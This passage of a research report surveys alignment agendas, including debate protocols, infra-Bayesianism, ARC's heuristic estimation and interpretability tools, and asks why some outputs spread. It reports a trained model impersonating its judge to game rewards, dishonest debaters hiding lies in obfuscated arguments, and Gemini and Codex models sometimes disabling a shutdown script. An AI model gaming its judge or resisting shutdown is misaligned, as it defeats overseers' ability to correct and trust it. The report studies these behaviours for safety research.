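The proof gave no guarantee about computing time. In October 2026 Kosoy and Pathak supplied one for a special case in which linear equations describe the rewards and the adversary's options. Their learner runs in polynomial time, meaning its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. They also proved that several slightly more general cases are NP-hard, which means that a fast method for any of them would also solve many problems that most computer scientists believe have no fast solution.

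### Why infra-Bayesianism has few outside users

Kosoy and Pathak both work at CORAL, the laboratory that develops Kosoy's agenda, so their paper doesn't count as outside use. The clearest outside example comes from SPAR, a mentoring programme for AI safety research. In *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026), Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues present what they describe as the first working infra-Bayesian learning agent.

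In 99% of the simulated worlds in one test, the better of two arms carried a small chance of losing 1,000 points. A Bayesian agent whose prior put such traps in only 1% of worlds had a catastrophe rate of 65%, compared with 4% for the infra-Bayesian agent. But a Bayesian agent with the correct prior did just as well as the infra-Bayesian one. When only 1% of worlds had a trap, the infra-Bayesian agent's caution gave it a median regret of 39.6 points, compared with 0.4 for a Bayesian agent with the correct prior.

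Aryal and colleagues note that earlier work on infra-Bayesianism was mostly theoretical and gave little guidance on how to build an infra-Bayesian agent. The theory is also hard to learn. The full version uses unfamiliar mathematical objects for its updates, and every source they cite on infra-Bayesianism itself is a forum post.

Competition from older theories may matter as much. The philosopher Isaac Levi and the statistician Peter Walley developed the theory of credal sets decades ago, and researchers in robust reinforcement learning have studied worst-case planning since at least 2005. *Integral Imprecise Probability Metrics* (2025) describes several uses of credal sets in machine learning, and *Incentive Aware AI Regulations* (2026) takes its definitions from Walley's tradition. Someone who needs worst-case reasoning can often find it in this literature, so the spread of credal sets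 is not evidence of the use of infra-Bayesianism.

Kosoy's group has since renamed imprecise bandits "robust bandits", and the 2026 paper compares them in detail with standard problems in learning theory. If few researchers used the work mainly because it was hard to understand, more should now do so, but it is too early to tell.

### The debate game

Debate is meant to let people supervise AI systems much more capable than themselves. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed it in *AI safety via debate* while at OpenAI, and it is closely related to amplification. Two AI systems play a zero-sum game in which each answers a question and then they take turns making short statements. A human judge decides which system gave the most true and useful information.

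Suppose Alice and Bob are debating where the judge should go on holiday. Alice suggests Alaska and Bob suggests Bali. Alice objects that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an express service takes only two weeks. The judge now has to settle only this point, not compare everything about the two places. The agenda's central hypothesis is that in such a game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". If so, training AI systems to win the game should make them honest.

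Irving and colleagues supported this with a theorem about an idealised game in which the judge is a program that runs in polynomial time. Alone, the judge can answer only questions in the class P. If one AI system can give it a solution to check, it can answer questions in the class NP. With a debate of polynomial length and perfect play, it can answer any question in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. The proof relies on the known fact that any question in PSPACE can be written in the form "is there a first move such that, for every reply, there is a next move, and so on, after which the judge accepts?" This is equivalent to asking which debater would win.

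Counting primes shows how a short debate can settle a long calculation. There are 25 primes up to 100, but suppose Alice claims there are 26. She must also give a count for each half of the range. The true counts are 15 and 10, so if hers add up to 26, at least one is wrong. Bob points to a half with a wrong count, Alice divides it again, and so on until they disagree about whether a single number is prime, which the judge can check. For a range of a billion billion numbers, this takes only about 60 steps.

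The theorem assumes that the debaters always find the best move, however much computing this takes, and that the judge never makes a mistake. Irving and colleagues presented it as an analogy. They also ran a small experiment with images of handwritten digits, in which two debaters showed pixels to a judge that could see only six. Debate raised the judge's accuracy from 59.4% to 88.9%.

### Arguments whose flaws nobody can find

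Real debaters have limited computing power, and in 2020 the researcher Beth Barnes described how a dishonest debater could exploit this. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the problem with prime numbers.

Suppose Alice claims that a huge number is prime when it is the product of two large primes. She divides the numbers from 2 to its square root into ten ranges and claims that none of them contains a factor. A quick test shows Bob that the number isn't prime, so he knows that one of her ten claims is false. To find out which, he would have to factor the number, which would take far too long. If he guesses, he will probably pick a true claim and lose. Alice can't locate the factor either, but she doesn't need to. Debate relies on lies being harder to tell than to refute, and in this case they are easier. Such obfuscated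 arguments also came up in Barnes's experiments.

In prover-estimator debate, Bob gives each of Alice's smaller claims a probability of being true, instead of having to find the flaw. Alice then picks one claim to debate further and says whether Bob's probability is too high or too low. She gains only if she is right about the direction, and the gain depends on the size of the error. In the factoring example, Bob can give each claim a 90% chance. Alice will probably pick a true one, for which Bob's estimate is only ten percentage points too low. If she divides that claim's range in the same way, his next error will probably be about one percentage point.

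Brown-Cohen and colleagues proved that an honest Bob can win on average against a dishonest Alice without much more computing power than she has. An honest Alice can also win, but only if her argument is stable. An argument is ρ-stable if, whenever each smaller claim has at most a probability ε of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a probability ρε of being wrong.

For instance, suppose Alice argues that a drug works because most of 99 studies support it.

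| Studies that Alice counts as supportive | Errors needed to overturn her conclusion | ρ |
|---|---|---|
| 66 | 17 | 66/17, or about 3.9 |
| 50 | 1 | 50 |

The new protocol therefore only partly resolves the objection. If the only arguments Alice can find for a true conclusion are unstable, she loses, because the protocol can't distinguish them from obfuscated ones. A long proof in which every step must hold is unstable in this sense. Rejecting such arguments is safer than accepting obfuscated ones, but it limits the questions debate can settle. The guarantee against dishonesty also holds only on average over many questions. The computation Bob needs grows exponentially with the number of smaller claims per step, so Alice can make only a few at a time.

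An early version of the paper had an error in its main theorem, which came from the definition of stability. Three of the current co-authors, who work at Berkeley and the University of Texas at Austin, found and corrected the error. They then worked with Jonah Brown-Cohen of Google DeepMind on a simpler protocol. Li, Xun and colleagues published this protocol in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* in October 2026.

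In this version, Alice states which of the smaller claims are true. Bob can win immediately by showing that her argument is too sensitive to errors, or he can pick a claim to debate further. If Alice counts 66 supportive studies when there are really no more than 49, at least 17 of those 66 claims are false. Bob doesn't need to know which ones, because picking at random gives him at least a 26% chance of finding a false one. Over three rounds, he has at least a 1.7% chance of exposing her. Repeating the debate 300 times would therefore catch her more than 99% of the time, whereas a full check would cover almost a million claims.

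This guarantee holds for each individual question, and honesty is the best strategy whatever the other debater does. Li and colleagues also proved that no protocol can do substantially better if it treats human judgement as a black box, which the debaters can consult but know nothing else about. To handle less stable arguments, researchers will have to assume something about how people judge.

### How debate has done in experiments

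The best-known early test is *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024), in which judges chose between two answers to a question about a science-fiction story they couldn't read. Two language models that could read the story argued for opposite answers. For comparison, other judges questioned a single adviser, which argued for the right answer half the time.

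| Help available | Model judges correct | Human judges correct |
|---|---|---|
| None | 48% | 60% |
| One adviser | 54% | 78% |
| Debate | 76% | 88% |

More persuasive debaters made the model judges more accurate, while more persuasive advisers made them less accurate. This is what we would expect if the core bet were right. But the debaters could show the judges verified quotations from the story, so debate may have helped mainly by giving the judges evidence they lacked. Later experiments in which judges could see all the information had more mixed results.

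In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) tested debate on programming problems and logic puzzles that the judge could see in full. Adding a critic helped in three of five pairings of a strong model with a weaker judge. In those three, the critic was better than the judge at recognising wrong answers, and the judge checked the critic's claims instead of just summarising them. Further rounds of argument made no measurable difference, although in theory much of debate's power comes from having many rounds.

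Google DeepMind tested debate as a training method in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026). A model learned to solve mathematics problems from the verdicts of a weaker model, the judge. Without a critic, the model learned to fool the judge. Less than a third of the way through training, about 90% of its solutions contained text that impersonated the judge or a critic. When the model also learned to criticise its own solutions, with a reward for persuading the judge that they were wrong, the judge stayed reliable for much longer.

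The best accuracy was 74.7% with debate and 72.6% without it. Training on the correct answers reached 77.3%, so debate closed about 45% of the gap. The improvement is small, but accuracy with debate also stayed near its peak instead of falling. Stable accuracy matters for tasks with no answer key, where developers can't tell when to stop training. The critic needed a strict word limit, because without one it won almost every debate by writing at length, which the judge found convincing. Kenton and colleagues think critics will learn to fool the judge unless developers restrict them.

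People may benefit more from debate than models do. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) tested judges on little-known scientific and technological developments, and arranged for about half of the judges to start with a mistaken general belief. Reading a debate raised people's accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while advice from a single adviser did not help. Among the model judges, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, but Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, though that fall could be due to chance. Each question had only two possible answers, so even after the debate people did only moderately better than guessing.

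### Estimating failures too rare to observe

Heuristic estimation is the agenda of the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit that Christiano founded after leaving OpenAI. It concerns failures too rare to appear in tests. If an AI system would cause a catastrophe on one input in a billion, a million random tests would miss the failure 99.9% of the time. ARC hopes to estimate the probability of such a failure from the structure of the network instead.

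A heuristic estimator takes a mathematical expression and an argument about it, which need not be a proof, and returns an estimate. *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) argues that a good estimator should not be able to predict its own errors. If it could predict that its estimate was 2 too low, it should already have added 2. The paper also identifies obstacles to building an accurate estimator with the desired properties.

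ARC earlier focused on getting models to report what they know but don't show, such as that a burglar has tampered with a security camera. *My Trip to the Alignment Research Center* (2025), a visitor's account, describes this problem as philosophically sensible but hard to turn into experiments. In 2025 ARC set out to learn about a network's outputs more efficiently than by running it on random inputs, a goal that its *Competing with sampling* presents as more concrete.

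The matching sampling principle is the conjecture that, for any network design and any level of precision, some method can estimate a network's average output from its weights at least as accurately as random sampling does with the same amount of computing. The comparison is an average over networks of that design with random weights.

A single artificial neuron shows why this is plausible. Suppose its input follows a standard bell curve and the neuron replaces negative values with zero. Its average output is exactly 1/√(2π), or about 0.399. An estimate from 100 random inputs would typically be off by about 0.06, and reducing the error to 0.006 would take 10,000 inputs.

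The inputs to later layers of a network no longer follow an exact bell curve. Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) handle this in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* by tracking averages, correlations and finer corrections from layer to layer. They proved that, for high enough precision, their method is faster than sampling by a factor that grows in proportion to the number of neurons per layer. In tests on networks with four hidden layers of 256 neurons, it was sometimes more than 100 times as efficient as sampling, and its advantage was larger for rarer events.

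These were simple, untrained networks with random weights. In June 2026, ARC's Michael Winer described the rest of the plan in a personal account, *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (Winer, 2026). Researchers would detect structure as training adds it to a model, use that structure to improve their estimate of how often the model would cause a catastrophe, and then train the model to lower that estimate.

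Winer calls the method for random networks one of the "crown jewels" of the approach. This is real progress, but on the part of the plan that is easiest to state precisely. ARC also needs tools for detecting learned structure, a way to deal with realistic inputs, and a mathematical definition of good behaviour. It doesn't yet have a clear definition of "mechanistic", its word for the kind of estimator it wants, but the core idea is that the estimator should never assume that unobserved behaviour resembles observed behaviour.

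### Whether separable results kept these agendas going

Debate's theorems have let outsiders work on parts of the agenda. *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* (2026) takes an impossibility result about proving a claim without giving away the solution and extends it to debate. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) uses the existing theory as background for a different worry, that honest debaters could still disclose information they shouldn't. Neither contribution requires believing that debate will make very capable AI safe.

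Precise theorems also helped the debate agenda recover from a serious objection, the problem of obfuscated arguments. The PSPACE result explicitly assumed unlimited computing power, so researchers could see which assumption had failed and look for protocols that didn't need it.

Debate may have survived for other reasons. Geoffrey Irving kept working on it after he left OpenAI, including at UK AISI, and Google DeepMind has paid for large experiments. Companies also increasingly use AI judges in training, so they have a commercial reason to want judges that models can't fool. Infra-Bayesianism has separable theorems too, but they have attracted far fewer people. Debate had the advantage that a researcher could test a simple version with two language models and a list of questions, without learning the theory.

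The Alignment Research Center (ARC) had already worked for several years on goals that were harder to turn into concrete problems, so its founder's commitment and its funding probably did more than separable results to keep heuristic estimation going. Since 2025, ARC has had more to offer outsiders. Wu and colleagues released their code, and ARC has launched a public contest with the competition platform AIcrowd to improve on their algorithms. Winer thinks academics could each work on a type of network or mathematical function they already know well. They could do this without accepting ARC's plan, but their estimators would help with alignment only if someone also supplied the missing parts.

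## How well modularity, legibility and cost explain the cases

Almost every output in these cases works without the agenda that produced it, including the ones that hardly anyone has taken up.

| Output | What it needs from its agenda | Who can judge it | Cost to try | Outside use | What became of the agenda |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLHF | Nothing | Anyone who can compare two answers | Often tens of thousands of human comparisons | Throughout the AI industry | Little work on amplification as first proposed |
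| Amplification's training scheme | The core bet | Machine-learning researchers, but only on toy problems | Someone to divide up the tasks | Almost none | As above |
| Steering vectors | Nothing | Anyone with a standard test | Minutes on one graphics processor | Dozens of papers, some company safety tests | Shard theory stalled |
| Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) | Very little | Anyone with a practical task, though nobody can check for "true" features | High to train, low to download | Many papers, including in biology | Google DeepMind and Anthropic chose more modest aims |
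| Weak-to-strong experiment | Nothing | Machine-learning researchers and statisticians | Two models and some labelled data | A series of papers, many of them theoretical | OpenAI closed the team |
| Logical induction | Nothing | Logicians | A long paper to learn, and an algorithm too slow to run | One clear successor theory | MIRI parted with the team |
| Program cooperation and reflective oracles | Nothing | Logicians and game theorists | Fairly short proofs to learn | A few papers, one of them from Google | As above |
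| Infra-Bayesianism | Nothing | Learning theorists, with effort | Unfamiliar mathematics to learn | One project in a mentoring programme | Still running |
| Debate | Nothing | Complexity theorists and machine-learning researchers | Two models and a list of questions | Google DeepMind and several universities | Still running |
| ARC's estimators | Nothing | Anyone who can compare them with random sampling | Low, since the code is free | A public contest, but little else so far | Still running |

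Modularity barely varies across the table's second column, so it can't explain why RLHF has so many more users than logical induction. It varies so little partly because this report defines an output as a separable product, which excludes most work that depends on an agenda's core bet. Amplification's training scheme is the one clear exception in the table.

### RLHF and amplification

RLHF and amplification came from overlapping groups of researchers, about a year apart. Only RLHF, which doesn't need people to split hard judgements into easier ones, became widespread. Modularity predicts this result, but so do legibility and cost. Anyone could see whether RLHF had improved a model's answers, whereas most of the evidence for amplification came from toy problems. Amplification also cost more, because someone had to divide up the tasks.

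OpenAI's project on summarising novels partly separates the effect of cost from that of the other factors. Dividing up the books made human judgements far cheaper, but this could not make up for weak results, since most of the summaries were still worse than human-written ones.

Modularity predicts that an output loses users when people stop believing the bet it relies on. Amplification can't be used to test this because it had hardly any outside users to lose. Ought's experiments, the main evidence against amplification's bet, were also ambiguous.

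AI feedback is a more informative case. It keeps amplification's idea that AI should help supply the training signal but doesn't split questions into parts, and it has become a common way to train language models. So the part of amplification that spread was the part that didn't depend on its core bet. But AI feedback is also cheaper than human labellers, so cost could explain its success equally well.

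### Steering vectors and sparse autoencoders

Steering vectors and SAEs are both portable, and researchers can try both on standard tasks. They differ mainly in cost, since making a steering vector takes minutes and training a good SAE takes a lot of computing power. Many researchers worked on SAEs despite the expense. Arb Research estimated that the equivalent of 50 to 100 full-time researchers were working on SAEs and similar methods in 2025, and listed 44 pieces of work from that year.

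Many of these researchers could download trained SAEs instead of training their own. This fits the prediction that uptake rises when a tool takes fewer resources to use. But leading companies were also promoting SAEs at the time as a way to find a model's true parts, so the timing doesn't show whether easier access or promotion mattered more.

SAEs provide the best evidence for modularity in any of the cases. They did not become harder to understand or more expensive to use when researchers began to doubt that SAE features were a network's true parts. But people who had hoped for a complete list of features lost their main reason for using SAEs, while biologists could still use them to look for unlabelled proteins as well as before.

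### Logical induction and infra-Bayesianism

Researchers can use logical induction or infra-Bayesianism without holding a particular view of AI, and each has about one clear piece of outside work. Logical induction is easier to judge because it has formal papers and a familiar betting argument, whereas the outside researchers who used infra-Bayesianism relied on forum posts for the theory.

Programs can run simple versions of infra-Bayesianism in a reasonable time, whereas the logical induction algorithm is too slow for any practical purpose. This advantage doesn't seem to have brought infra-Bayesianism many users, though so few papers use either framework that one more would change the comparison.

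Outsiders have used infra-Bayesianism and logical induction about equally, although only infra-Bayesianism still has a laboratory supporting it. Continued support for an agenda therefore doesn't guarantee that outsiders will use its theorems.

MIRI's own results make a better comparison, since they came from one institute within a few years and lost its support at the same time. FairBot and reflective oracles have had more uptake than logical induction. Both are easier to learn, and both answered questions game theorists were already asking. This is some evidence for the cost and legibility explanations, but it doesn't show how much each contributed.

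### Properties that occur together

Grading each property as high or low gives eight possible combinations, but the ten entries in the table fill only about four. Five entries are modular, legible and inexpensive: steering vectors, the weak-to-strong experiment, debate, ARC's estimators and MIRI's results about games.

The table has no inexpensive output that is hard to judge or dependent on its agenda, so the cases can't show whether low cost would be enough without the other two properties.

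An improvement also tends to affect more than one property. Turner's group replaced a separate search for each steering vector with a subtraction, so the method needed less compute and was easier to understand. When researchers release their code, outsiders can run the method sooner and see exactly what it does.

RLHF is the clearest case of high legibility without low cost. It is among the most expensive outputs in the table but has by far the most users, so something else mattered more than cost.

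### Commercial demand

Companies paid for RLHF because it produced models that customers preferred. Arb Research estimates that most of the industry funds iterative alignment, the routine adjustment of models after their initial training, and that the equivalent of more than 500 full-time staff work on it. That staff figure is at least five times its estimate for SAEs.

Commercial demand explains the gap between RLHF and everything else better than modularity, legibility or cost does, but it explains the other cases in the table less well. No company needed a reflective oracle for a product, and the mathematicians who proved theorems about weak teachers were mostly answering an academic question.

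Demand for a better product also doesn't determine which method a company will choose. The many groups that wanted to train chatbots on human preferences could use either the original form of RLHF or DPO, and DPO spread quickly because it was simpler to run. Cost may therefore matter much more when several methods can do the same job than when only one can.

### Researchers who took their methods with them

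Most of the widely used outputs also had someone who took them to a new employer. Former OpenAI staff took RLHF and weak-to-strong generalization to Anthropic, and Geoffrey Irving took debate to the UK's AI Security Institute. Marcus Hutter played a similar role for reflective oracles.

Some evidence from machine learning suggests that this kind of contact matters. *Let's Strengthen Verifiability If We Can't Enforce Reproducibility* (Hicsonmez, Samet and Marlet, 2026) describes an experiment in which the researcher Edward Raff tried to reproduce 255 papers without looking at their authors' code. He succeeded with 63.5%. When the authors helped, the figure was 85%.

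The best predictor of success in Raff's experiment was readability, meaning clear details and informative pseudocode. Legibility and personal contact may therefore partly substitute for each other, since a clear paper answers questions that a reader would otherwise have to ask its authors. But the authors who helped may also have written better papers, and reproducing a method isn't the same as adopting it.

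Work did not always spread when a researcher carried it to a new group. Alex Turner took steering vectors to Google DeepMind, but the project to use them on Gemini failed. Abram Demski wrote a successor to logical induction with two researchers from outside MIRI, but no other outside researchers have clearly followed. SAEs reached Stanford's protein researchers without an obvious carrier, perhaps because published papers and free software were enough.

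### Competition from simpler methods

An output might also last simply because it works better than the alternatives. This explains two of the best-documented disappointments. Steering did worse than prompting on Gemini, and SAEs did worse than linear probes at detecting harmful requests.

Neither method had become less modular, harder to judge or more expensive. Modularity, legibility and cost describe only the output itself, so they leave out something outside it that a potential user would ask about.

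Infra-Bayesianism has competition too, from older theories of worst-case reasoning. Logical induction has a more complete set of guarantees for a reasoner with limited time than any rival theory, but that advantage only helps if people need the guarantees, and few seem to.

### The arrival of large language models

The outputs with the most users all work on language models, while logical induction and infra-Bayesianism have little to do with them. Relevance to language models separates the widely used outputs in the table from the rest about as well as modularity, legibility and cost do together. Steering vectors are the clearest example. The method was first used on a network that moved a mouse through a maze, and it attracted wide interest only after researchers applied it to language models.

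Language models also changed the problems the agendas addressed. MIRI had started with theory partly because nobody knew what advanced AI would look like, and this reason became less persuasive as language models improved. Amplification was supposed to build a capable assistant from almost nothing. By 2022, companies had models that could already judge many answers, so they could use AI feedback without first showing that people can split up hard questions.

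The forum post *PSA* argues that little work in AI safety is directly about aligning superintelligent AI. If so, some agendas lost support because researchers moved to studying existing models. Tools that suited those models would then have stayed in use whatever happened to the agendas that produced them.

However, an agenda that can be applied to language models doesn't always last. OpenAI tried a form of amplification on GPT-3, but the agenda still lapsed. Reflective oracles can't run on any computer, yet Google researchers extended the theory in 2025. Language models may have helped motivate even that work by making it more urgent to understand how AI agents learn from one another.

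### The outputs nobody remembers

People know about these cases because something survived, or because an agenda was prominent enough for others to write about its decline, so a survival rate can't be estimated from them. Even a strong pattern among the survivors could mislead. If nine out of ten surviving outputs are modular, modularity made a difference only if it was less common among the outputs that disappeared.

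Most research has little visible influence after publication. Nearly half of the almost 57 million items in a major citation index had never been cited, according to a Berkeley Lab article about *Nature*'s 2014 list of the most-cited papers.

To find a survival rate, someone would have to list every agenda and its outputs at one date and follow them all for years. Arb Research's annual surveys could eventually provide such a list, although they miss much of the work that is hard to publish.

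### What studies of innovation have found

Research on how innovations spread covers far more cases, though few of them resemble alignment research. Tornatzky and Klein (1982) reviewed 75 articles on the characteristics of innovations and whether people adopted them. Compatibility, relative advantage and complexity had the most consistent relationship with adoption.

*Diffusion of Innovations and the Theory of Planned Behavior* (Weigel, Hazen and colleagues, 2014) updated the analysis with 58 studies of information systems. It combined the studies' correlations, giving more weight to larger studies. The last column of the table lists what seem to be the nearest equivalents among the explanations considered here.

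| Characteristic | Meaning | Correlation with adoption | Nearest equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compatibility | Fits people's values, experience and needs | 0.43 | Modularity, legibility, demand |
| Relative advantage | Seems better than what it would replace | 0.42 | Competition from simpler methods |
| Observability | Others can see its results | 0.38 | Legibility |
| Trialability | People can try it on a small scale | 0.32 | Adoption cost |
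| Complexity | Seems hard to understand and use | −0.28 | Legibility, adoption cost |

A correlation of 0.43 accounts for about 18% of the variation in adoption, and one of −0.28 for about 8%. Complexity was also the only characteristic whose effect was inconsistent across the studies. This is mild evidence that an innovation's advantages and its fit with what people already do matter more than its simplicity.

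A method can be compatible with a researcher's needs because it works on its own, because it uses familiar concepts, or because an employer wants a better product. The alignment cases would need to separate these reasons, and the high correlation doesn't show which of them matters.

The studies also measured how innovations seemed to the people deciding whether to adopt them, and someone who already wants a product will probably describe it as useful and easy to use. Weigel and colleagues' strongest correlation, 0.53, was with a favourable attitude to adopting the innovation, which is hardly an independent explanation. They also counted intentions to adopt alongside actual adoption, although many people who intend to use something never do.

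### The most-cited papers of the century

The most successful papers in science often offer something readers can use. In 2025 *Nature* ranked the 25 most-cited papers published since 2000 by the median of their results in five databases. According to Bela, in *AI paper by 4 Chinese paved way for ChatGPT, AlphaGo*, first place went to a 2016 paper on residual networks, a design that keeps very deep neural networks from losing performance.

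Second place went to a method for calculating how active a gene is. UF College of Pharmacy's *UF pharmacy professor's paper ranks No. 2 in citations this century* (2025) explains that scientists had often relied on an extra step, a standard curve, which made the process more complex. The new method gave them a simple equation. Since the underlying laboratory technique already existed, this is a good example of a method succeeding because it took less work to use.

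According to the University of Toronto's *Four papers authored by U of T scholars*, the paper that introduced the transformer, the design behind today's language models, ranked seventh, and AlexNet ranked eighth. A review of deep learning ranked 16th, and the list also included guidelines for reporting systematic reviews. None of these requires its users to accept a larger research programme.

*Characterizing highly cited method and non-method papers using citation contexts* (Small, 2018) examined how other researchers write about the 1,000 most-cited biomedical papers. Words about usefulness were the best sign that a paper described a method, while expressions of uncertainty were more important for identifying non-method papers. Scientists can use a method that works without settling a theoretical question, which is roughly what portability means.

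A list of the most-cited papers leaves out the many methods that nobody adopted, so it can't show that a new method has a better chance of succeeding than a new theory.

### Whether releasing code brings citations

If adoption cost matters, papers with public code should have more influence than papers without it. In machine learning, they at least have more citations. Hicsonmez and colleagues found that papers with public code at five major conferences between 2021 and 2025 had, on average, more than twice as many citations as those without. Zhou, Brunke and Tao found in *What is the Impact of Releasing Code with Publications?* (2023) that the top 1% of papers at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, consistently had public code.

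These comparisons don't show that the code caused the citations. Well-funded groups may be more likely both to release code and to write influential papers. Researchers may also put more effort into the code for a paper they expect to do well.

*Does the Market of Citations Reward Reproducible Work?* (2022) helps a little with this problem, since it uses a statistical model and Raff's record of which papers he could reproduce. Papers with code had higher citation rates, and so did papers he could reproduce. Both results fit the idea that people build on work they can get running, but neither rules out that these papers were better overall.

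The largest study with detailed controls, *An analysis of the effects of sharing research data, code, and preprints* (Colavizza, Cadwallader and colleagues, 2024), found no significant citation advantage for sharing code. It examined about 122,000 articles and controlled for field, date, number of authors and the authors' previous success. Articles posted as preprints (free early versions) had 20.2% more citations, and articles with data in a public repository had 4.3% more.

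More than four-fifths of those articles came from one publisher, PLOS, and most were about biology or medicine. Code may matter more in machine learning, where it often is the method. Colavizza and colleagues also suggest that, outside computer science, people who use shared code may cite or link to the code itself rather than the article. If so, their study would miss the uses it was meant to detect.

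A few very successful papers can also distort an average. Suppose that papers without code typically have 10 citations. If nine papers with code also have 10 each and a tenth has 200, the papers with code average 29, although most of them have no more citations than papers without code. *Eleven Years of BRACIS* (2026) reports a similar effect at a Brazilian AI conference, where openness was no longer reliably associated with citations after a few exceptional papers on Portuguese were removed.

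Some evidence about data comes from medical imaging. *The Role of Publicly Available Data in MICCAI Papers* (2019) reviewed 500 conference papers, and those that used public datasets had over 60% more citations. The study does not claim that public data caused the difference, and public datasets tend to cover popular problems, which would attract citations anyway.

Together, these studies weakly support the adoption-cost explanation. They show that influential machine-learning papers usually come with code, but not how much less influential those papers would have been without it.

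### Citation without dependence

Even a real increase in citations might not mean that more people use a result. In *From Insights to Actions*, Mosbach, Gautam and colleagues (2024) studied this for interpretability and analysis research on language, a broader field than the one that produced SAEs. They built a network of 185,384 papers from every paper at two leading language-processing conferences between 2018 and 2023, the papers these cited, and the papers that cited them. They also surveyed 138 people in the field and classified 556 papers by theme.

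By ordinary measures, interpretability research was influential. A randomly chosen interpretability paper from the 2023 conferences had a 57.1% chance of having more citations than a randomly chosen machine translation paper. Most citations of interpretability papers came from outside the subfield. Among survey respondents who worked on other topics, 60% said interpretability had given them research ideas.

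Respondents were more cautious about the effect of interpretability research on progress. Most agreed that progress in language processing over the previous five years would have been slower without it, but not impossible. People who worked on interpretability or read the most about it rated its effect lower than others did. They may know the field better, or they may be thinking of its average papers while outsiders think of the best-known ones.

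Mosbach and colleagues then looked at the 50 most-cited papers outside interpretability. These often cited interpretability work, but 28 of them had no interpretability paper among their major influences, according to the academic search engine Semantic Scholar. The researchers concluded that interpretability findings were probably not driving the most influential work elsewhere.

Other researchers cited the leading interpretability papers mostly as background, but they cited leading papers from other areas mostly for their methods. Many of those other papers offered datasets, models or techniques that readers can use directly. Steering vectors and logical induction differ in the same way, since people run steering vectors but mostly describe logical induction in later papers.

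Findings can nevertheless lead to new methods. Mosbach and colleagues examined papers strongly influenced by the ten most-cited interpretability papers. More than a third of the influenced papers from outside interpretability proposed new methods, such as ways to reduce bias or choose examples for a prompt. A finding that people can't apply directly may therefore still be useful, but only after someone turns it into a tool.

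These figures don't apply directly to the alignment cases. The study began with two conferences and left out the main machine-learning ones, as well as the forums and company websites where much alignment research appears. The respondents also chose to answer a survey about interpretability, so they may have been unusually interested in it.

### What citation counts miss

Citation counts are imprecise even for the most famous papers. The paper on residual networks had 103,756 citations in one of *Nature*'s databases and 254,074 in another. For a theory with a handful of outside users, differences in database coverage could easily change the result.

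A citation can come from someone who relies on a method, mentions it in an introduction, or argues against it. Other records come closer to measuring use. Hicsonmez and colleagues counted how often the code for one paper acknowledges the code for another, which usually means its authors borrowed or adapted something. The most popular fifth of the acknowledged projects received 81.5% of the acknowledgements. Colavizza and colleagues suggest downloads and copies as better measures for software.

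These records don't cover what companies do in private. Thousands of people may work with RLHF every day without publishing anything about it. Anthropic's use of steering vectors to check the safety tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5 is among the clearest examples of a research output being used in practice, but it would add only a few citations to any count.

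## Should researchers aim for portable results?

Researchers disagree about whether to favor problems whose results they can check within a few years. Such work tends to produce portable outputs that many people use, such as steering vectors, and seldom produces ones that few people use, such as logical induction. Some researchers think the field needs much more of this work, while others think it already crowds out work on the most important problems.

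### The case for quick feedback

Neel Nanda's interpretability team at Google DeepMind made the case for checkable work in December 2025, when it explained why it no longer aimed at complete reverse-engineering. The team argues that researchers can easily fool themselves about their progress. For instance, it spent months making sparse autoencoders (SAEs) more accurate but learned little about whether SAEs could do what it hoped.

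Its remedy is to give each project a proxy task, an objective test on today's models that tracks progress towards a goal for future ones. Anthropic's challenge to find a model's hidden goal, for example, is a proxy task for uncovering such goals in future AI. The team also recommends trying the simplest methods first. Open-ended exploration is fine, but researchers should pause after about two weeks and ask whether it is producing anything useful.

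The team followed this advice when it studied why models sometimes resist shutdown. Gemini 2.5 Pro was working through a series of maths problems when it learned that the computer would shut down before it had finished. It could prevent this by disabling a script, and sometimes did so even after an instruction to allow the shutdown. The researchers read the model's written reasoning rather than examining its activations. The reasoning suggested that the model was confused about whether the problems or the shutdown took priority. When the researchers told it that the shutdown did, it always complied.

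That explanation did not cover every model, as another group, Palisade, found that some Codex models still occasionally resisted after the same clarification. Relatedly, Nanda's team warns that a method can do well on a proxy task but fail at the real one. A lie detector that catches only explicit admissions, such as "I should lie now", might get a perfect score on the proxy task and still miss a model that lies strategically.

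The team wants its work to pay off within about ten years, and especially values work that would help if artificial general intelligence (AGI) arrived in two to five years. But it would want fast feedback even if AGI were 20 years away, because it thinks long-term progress usually consists of shorter steps, which researchers take faster when they can check them.

### The case against easy problems

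A year earlier, John Wentworth (2024) had argued in *The Field of AI Alignment* that alignment researchers already favored checkable work far too much. He compares most of them to the drunk who lost his keys in the park but looks for them under a streetlight because he can see there.

Wentworth's main argument is about which researchers stay in the field. In his example, two new graduates, Alice and Bob, each spend a few months on alignment. Alice tries to work out how to get a model to report what it knows, the problem that the Alignment Research Center (ARC) once worked on. She comes to understand why it is hard, correctly concludes that she is getting nowhere, and moves to AI governance. Bob works on debate and produces small but tangible results. Wentworth thinks these results don't help solve any problem likely to decide humanity's survival. But Bob feels that he is making progress,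 and his funders can see that he has produced something, so he stays. If this happens often enough, most of the people left in the field will be working on easy problems.

Companies may add to the effect. Wentworth imagines a chief executive who wants to build AGI first and consults two safety experts. One thinks racing makes alignment hopeless, while the other's views could just about be read as allowing a race. The company adopts a version of the second expert's views that suits it even better.

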